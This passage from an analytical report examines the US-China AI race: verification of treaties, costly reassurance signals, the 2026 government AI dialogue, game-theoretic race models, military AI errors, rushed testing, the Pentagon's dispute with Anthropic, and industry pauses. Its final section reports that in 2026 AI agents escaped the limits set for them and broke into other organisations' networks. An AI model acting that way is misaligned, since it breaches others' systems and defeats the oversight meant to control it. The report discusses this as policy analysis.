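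The biggest data centres are hard to hide, so delays might be fairly short at first. Rendall and colleagues warn that this will not last, because better algorithms are likely to let developers eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which counting big data centres would miss. They also question whether governments would accept the monitoring a treaty requires.

### Promises a rival could believe

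A state can also try to show that it would not misuse a lead. Patell and Guest borrow the idea of a costly signal from the study of international crises. Moving troops to a border is a costly signal of resolve, because a bluffing government would be less willing to do it. For reassurance, they start with "tying hands", which means making sure that breaking a promise would hurt the state that made it. For example, a president who publicly promised to respect China's sovereignty would lose face by breaking that promise.

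Such a promise separates a restrained government from an aggressive one only if

cost of breaking it > what an aggressive government would gain by breaking it

If an aggressive US president stood to gain 100 units from using overwhelming AI to dominate China and lose 5 from breaking a promise not to, he could make the promise, wait until he was strong enough, and break it. Patell and Guest think the usual penalties for breaking a promise would be small in this case. American voters, for example, might not punish a president for deceiving a rival, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

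Patell and Guest put more hope in what they call foreclosure guarantees, measures that would make domination difficult or impossible. Many of the technical options they discuss depend on technology that has not been invented yet. They also note that Chinese leaders may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America is on course to get one, or that America would use it against them. If Chinese leaders gave each of these a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, they would see a 12.5 percent chance that all three are true. A signal that lowered only the last figure to 20 percent would reduce the overall chance to 5 percent.

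The United States has given up some advantage to reassure a rival before. Patell and Guest note that at times in the Cold War it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. Its signals today are mixed. Rendall and colleagues observe that the American government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a country in an all-out race would not do. But it tightened them again in November 2026, and a Chinese analyst could reasonably treat either the loosening or the tightening as the true guide to American intentions.

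### The US-China dialogue

Washington and Beijing do talk about AI. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little followed. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said afterwards that the two countries "should work together to promote the development and governance of AI", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent's stated aim was the narrower one of keeping the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". The two governments can share that goal and still compete as hard as ever.

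The United States and China announced the dialogue's next steps in September, after Xi's visit to Washington. They planned to hold further talks by November and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The two governments could not agree on a name for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council calling it the "AI Dialogue". According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal.

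The missing details are the difficult part. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thought an AI agent that broke into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Without a quick explanation, the victim might assume the attack was deliberate.

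In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). None of this would slow either side down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be nearly as much as relations would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

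Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He did not define a major action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported.

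An inspector could hardly check such a promise. An army could keep a human in the loop during peacetime and remove the human with a software update on the first day of a war. The agreement might hold anyway, because neither government wants a machine to start a war by mistake, and a state that keeps a promise in its own interest needs less watching. That interest would weaken if waiting for a human meant losing a battle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA wants AI to act faster than its enemies. Liao also said that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there are clear rules about which decisions stay with people.

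Talks have not stopped other hostile activity either. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* quotes the Commission's finding that Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure went on before and after the summits. The United States restricted China's access to rented chips the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Each government can point to the other's conduct as a reason to keep arming, and the dialogue has so far done more to prevent accidents than to lower Richardson's *k*.

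## What speed costs in reliability and control

In his January 2026 memorandum for the Department of War, Hegseth told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. AI researchers worry most about a system that ignores its makers' intentions and escapes human control, but people also use the word more loosely, and might call a chatbot misaligned when it invents a fact. Hegseth may have meant something unrelated to AI safety. Managers call offices "aligned" when they agree, and the memorandum's only other uses of the word are about one policy agreeing with another, so he might have been telling officials not to wait for everyone's consent.

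Deploying military AI early is easier to defend when the risk is ordinary unreliability than when it is loss of control. A drone that works 80 percent of the time this year may save more soldiers than one that works 95 percent of the time next year. It is much harder to argue for early deployment of an AI that nobody can switch off.

### The break-even point

Written out, Hegseth's comparison means that racing pays if

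added chance of winning × value of winning > added chance of disaster × cost of disaster

Suppose racing raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 5. If the benefit of winning and the harm of disaster are both 100 units, racing adds 10 units of expected benefit and 5 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. If the harm of disaster is 300 units, the expected harm rises to 15 and racing is no longer worthwhile. Racing breaks even when disaster is twice as bad as winning is good.

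Evidence could narrow the estimates of some of these numbers. The added chance of winning depends on the size of the lead, which researchers can estimate to within a few months, and on how strongly the rival reacts, which nobody has measured for AI. The value of winning is partly subjective, though the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s suggests that governments tend to overestimate it.

An armed force could measure how much rushing a system raises the chance of ordinary errors by giving some units a rushed version and others a fully tested one, then counting the mistakes. There are no past loss-of-control disasters to count, so estimates of that risk depend on laboratory tests and surveys of experts. The possible harm ranges from one wrongly chosen target to a war with China or human extinction.

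The comparison should count only the chance of winning and the danger that racing adds. If China would build the same dangerous system anyway, part of the danger exists whatever the United States does, so an American race adds less than the total risk. Haste can increase the danger and also reduce the added chance of winning, because a rushed system may fail in battle.

### How competitors trade safety for speed

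How careful one competitor can afford to be depends on how careful the others are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

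score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

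Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could win by cutting its own to just under 0.2. B would do it, because a 20 percent chance of success is better than nothing. A therefore has to cut its own precautions until B can no longer gain by undercutting it. That happens at 0.3, A's lead in capability, where B could win only by dropping precautions altogether. A wins the race, with a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general

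leader's safety level = lead ÷ *e*

up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, A could afford a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 percent.

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have, with *µ* at 1, gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% |
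| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity make these races more dangerous. Surprisingly, ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know it has a close rival has less reason to cut its precautions to almost nothing. The risk also depends on *µ*, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. If *µ* were four times as high, the risk for two bitter enemies with full information would fall from 67 percent to 23 percent, because recklessness would gain them little.

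The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which is far too pessimistic for most military software. It also assumes that the team with the best score always wins, although research usually involves luck.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a two-state version of the model and finds that knowing a rival's capabilities is partly less dangerous. States cut corners when they learn that they are close, but relax when they learn that they are far apart. On balance, it is safer for both sides to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, except when a small lead makes victory almost certain. Albert Einstein's case illustrates the harm of not knowing. He said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic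 bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

If the breakthrough argument is right, published test scores for AI models may therefore be dangerous, because American and Chinese models are close in capability and a small lead would be decisive. If the adoption argument is right and advantages are modest and temporary, the same scores may calm both sides. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is riskier when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because a state's own caution then protects it less. This probably applies to military AI, since the side that comes second will still field its systems.

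### When self-interest favours a pause

Bitter enemies in Armstrong's model regard disaster as no worse than losing. Roussel and colleagues drop that restriction in their model of two states that can race or pause. When the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*, where *C* can be as large as one likes. If the two are equally capable and make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. With one of the paper's settings for uncertainty about the technology, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time. Its AI then has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. For state A, this works out as follows:

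| | A wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| A races, B pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| A pauses, B races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% |

If B pauses, racing raises A's chance of a safe victory by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points, so A benefits from racing only if *C* is below 1.6. If B races, racing too raises A's chance of a safe victory by about 24 points and the chance of catastrophe by less than 3, because most of that danger already exists. A then benefits from racing if *C* is below about nine. When *C* is below 1.6, only a race is stable. Between 1.6 and about nine, the two states could settle into either a pause or a race, and above that each would pause whatever the other did.

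These thresholds depend heavily on how much racing improves a state's chance of winning. If the paper's measure of uncertainty doubles, a state that races alone wins only 68 percent of the time, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The model makes some assumptions that favour pausing. Pausing carries no risk, and a state that pauses can still win, so if both pause, one of them is certain to end up with a safe superintelligence. A real moratorium might delay the benefits for decades or prevent them altogether. Each state also chooses only once and has no option to continue slowly with more safety work. The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes.

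Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the cost of losing control, *C*, as high, which would bring a pause closer. They cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as one example, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Hegseth's memorandum gives little indication that the Pentagon sees *C* as rising.

### Errors that armed forces have already made

The best-known error by military AI so far is the false report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026, when the United States was at war with Iran. CNN reported the episode on 18 September, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

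The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, along with other public information and classified intercepts. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into an intelligence report, which the officers who received it treated as ordinary intelligence. Aircraft were in the air and troops were getting ready to board when officials looked at the evidence more closely.

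CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was really carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The Pentagon did not respond. Other news organisations have mostly repeated CNN's account, so their reports add little to its credibility.

Speed was probably part of the cause. Intelligence officials told CNN that the rush to adopt AI pressures analysts to produce reports faster. One source, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, said that AI lets people "get to a bad idea faster". Officials also said there was no single standard for checking AI output.

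But people have made almost the same mistake without AI. In 1993 American officials insisted that the Chinese ship *Yinhe* was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and the US Navy followed it for weeks. Inspectors who searched the ship in Saudi Arabia found none. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how many false reports analysts write with and without AI, which would be needed to judge what AI adds.

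It would also help to know how often the armed forces use these tools without trouble. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* mentions that users of GenAI.mil entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. If one prompt in a million led to a serious error, 30 million prompts would lead to 30 serious errors. A single known near miss is compatible with very reliable software and with dozens of errors that nobody noticed. One of CNN's sources said similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

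An older, better-documented case dates from March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. British investigators also blamed weaknesses in the crew's training and the lack of a working signal to identify the jet as friendly. Within two weeks another Patriot had killed a US Navy pilot. The Patriot followed fixed rules and did not learn from data as modern AI does, but its crew, like the officers who read the report on the Chinese ship, were formally in charge and had little means of checking the machine's output.

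### Testing in a hurry

Hegseth's memorandum lists testing, along with slow contracting and hiring, among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. He told them to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In May 2025 he had already ordered the office that oversees realistic testing of major weapons to cut its staff by about half.

In *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung of the Quincy Institute object that the Pentagon now measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. They overstate this a little, because Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact", but the monthly reports on his seven flagship projects are supposed to focus on how fast each one progresses.

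Claims about how well weapons perform need independent checks. After the 1991 Gulf War, defence officials and contractors claimed that laser-guided weapons could destroy one target with one bomb, but government auditors found that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones.

Testing takes time partly because rare failures are hard to rule out. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that

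failure rate < about 3 ÷ *n*

Showing that a system fails less than once in a hundred uses takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million. A computer can run thousands of trials on a chatbot overnight if someone has worked out the right answers beforehand, but trials of a drone swarm need aircraft, people and a test range.

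Frequent updates make this worse. A new model may fail in ways the old one did not, so the old trials are weaker evidence of its reliability, and Hegseth's 30-day deadline leaves little time to repeat them. An unnamed official quoted in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini in four days. That pace may be sensible for drafting letters, but nobody could run 300 realistic trials of a targeting system in that time.

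An enemy will also look for failures. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier models with clever inputs. A system that fails once in a thousand ordinary uses may fail every time after the enemy finds what confuses it, so a low error rate in peacetime can be misleading.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If tests cannot rule out a dangerous failure, an alternative is to keep a model away from the tasks where failure would be worst. AI companies do this through their terms of sale. But in his memorandum, Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he gave officials 180 days to add an "any lawful use" clause to contracts for AI services.

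Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for autonomous weapons, and the government briefly banned the company, as Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports. The company also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that today's models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight.

The Pentagon reasonably objects that an unelected company should not decide which lawful actions a country's armed forces may take, and that a contract term could get in the way during an unforeseen crisis. But "any lawful use" settles only whether a use is legal, and an AI model can be bad at legal tasks. The developer may know more about the model's weaknesses than the customer does. In a race, a company that insists on limits may also lose the contract to a less careful competitor, much as in Armstrong's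 model.

The dispute shows that removing limits for the sake of speed can also cause delays. In mid-July 2026 the US Air Force told major contractors to remove all Anthropic products from the software behind their weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month it told them they could disregard the instruction for now. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, had kept using Anthropic's Mythos model throughout. Its senior officials argued that finding weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. A former official said that shutting off Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament", which is the usual argument against slowing down but in this case applied to the Pentagon's own ban.

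### Slowing down while a rival does not

In 2026 AI companies' agents also escaped the limits set for them and broke into other organisations' networks. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by halting some of their work. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped its outside cyber evaluations and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that this pause would last until the company was confident in additional safeguards.

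On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to placing evaluators inside the company without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment. More than 1,300 AI workers have also called for slower development.

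Others, including people in the Trump administration, responded by asking, "What about China?" They fear losing a lead they put at about six months. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

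The strength of this answer depends on how long the pause lasts. If American developers stopped for two weeks and Chinese developers kept going, a seven-month lead would shrink to about six and a half months. A year's pause would eliminate it. The loss might be somewhat smaller, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to distil. Having evaluators inside a company, the one step that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to take, need not slow the company down much, so the danger from China is a weak argument against that step.

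The objection that a rival would keep racing is much stronger against a long pause by one side. In the model from Roussel and colleagues, a state whose rival races anyway barely reduces the risk of catastrophe by stopping, and gives up more than half its chance of winning. Supporters of a long pause therefore need some reason to think that China would join, and a way to check that it had. There is a little evidence of interest from Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, who thinks that Chinese officials are more willing to discuss limits on AI than on nuclear arms or missile defence, because they see a gap that may favour the United States.

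The Trump administration has accepted some delay. In August it told the leading American developers that the government would review new models before release to make sure they could not help make biological weapons or break into classified systems. The review exempts open models, which include many of the Chinese ones. An executive briefed on the policy said this made no sense, since open models can be just as dangerous. A review would delay a closed American model but not an open Chinese one with the same abilities.
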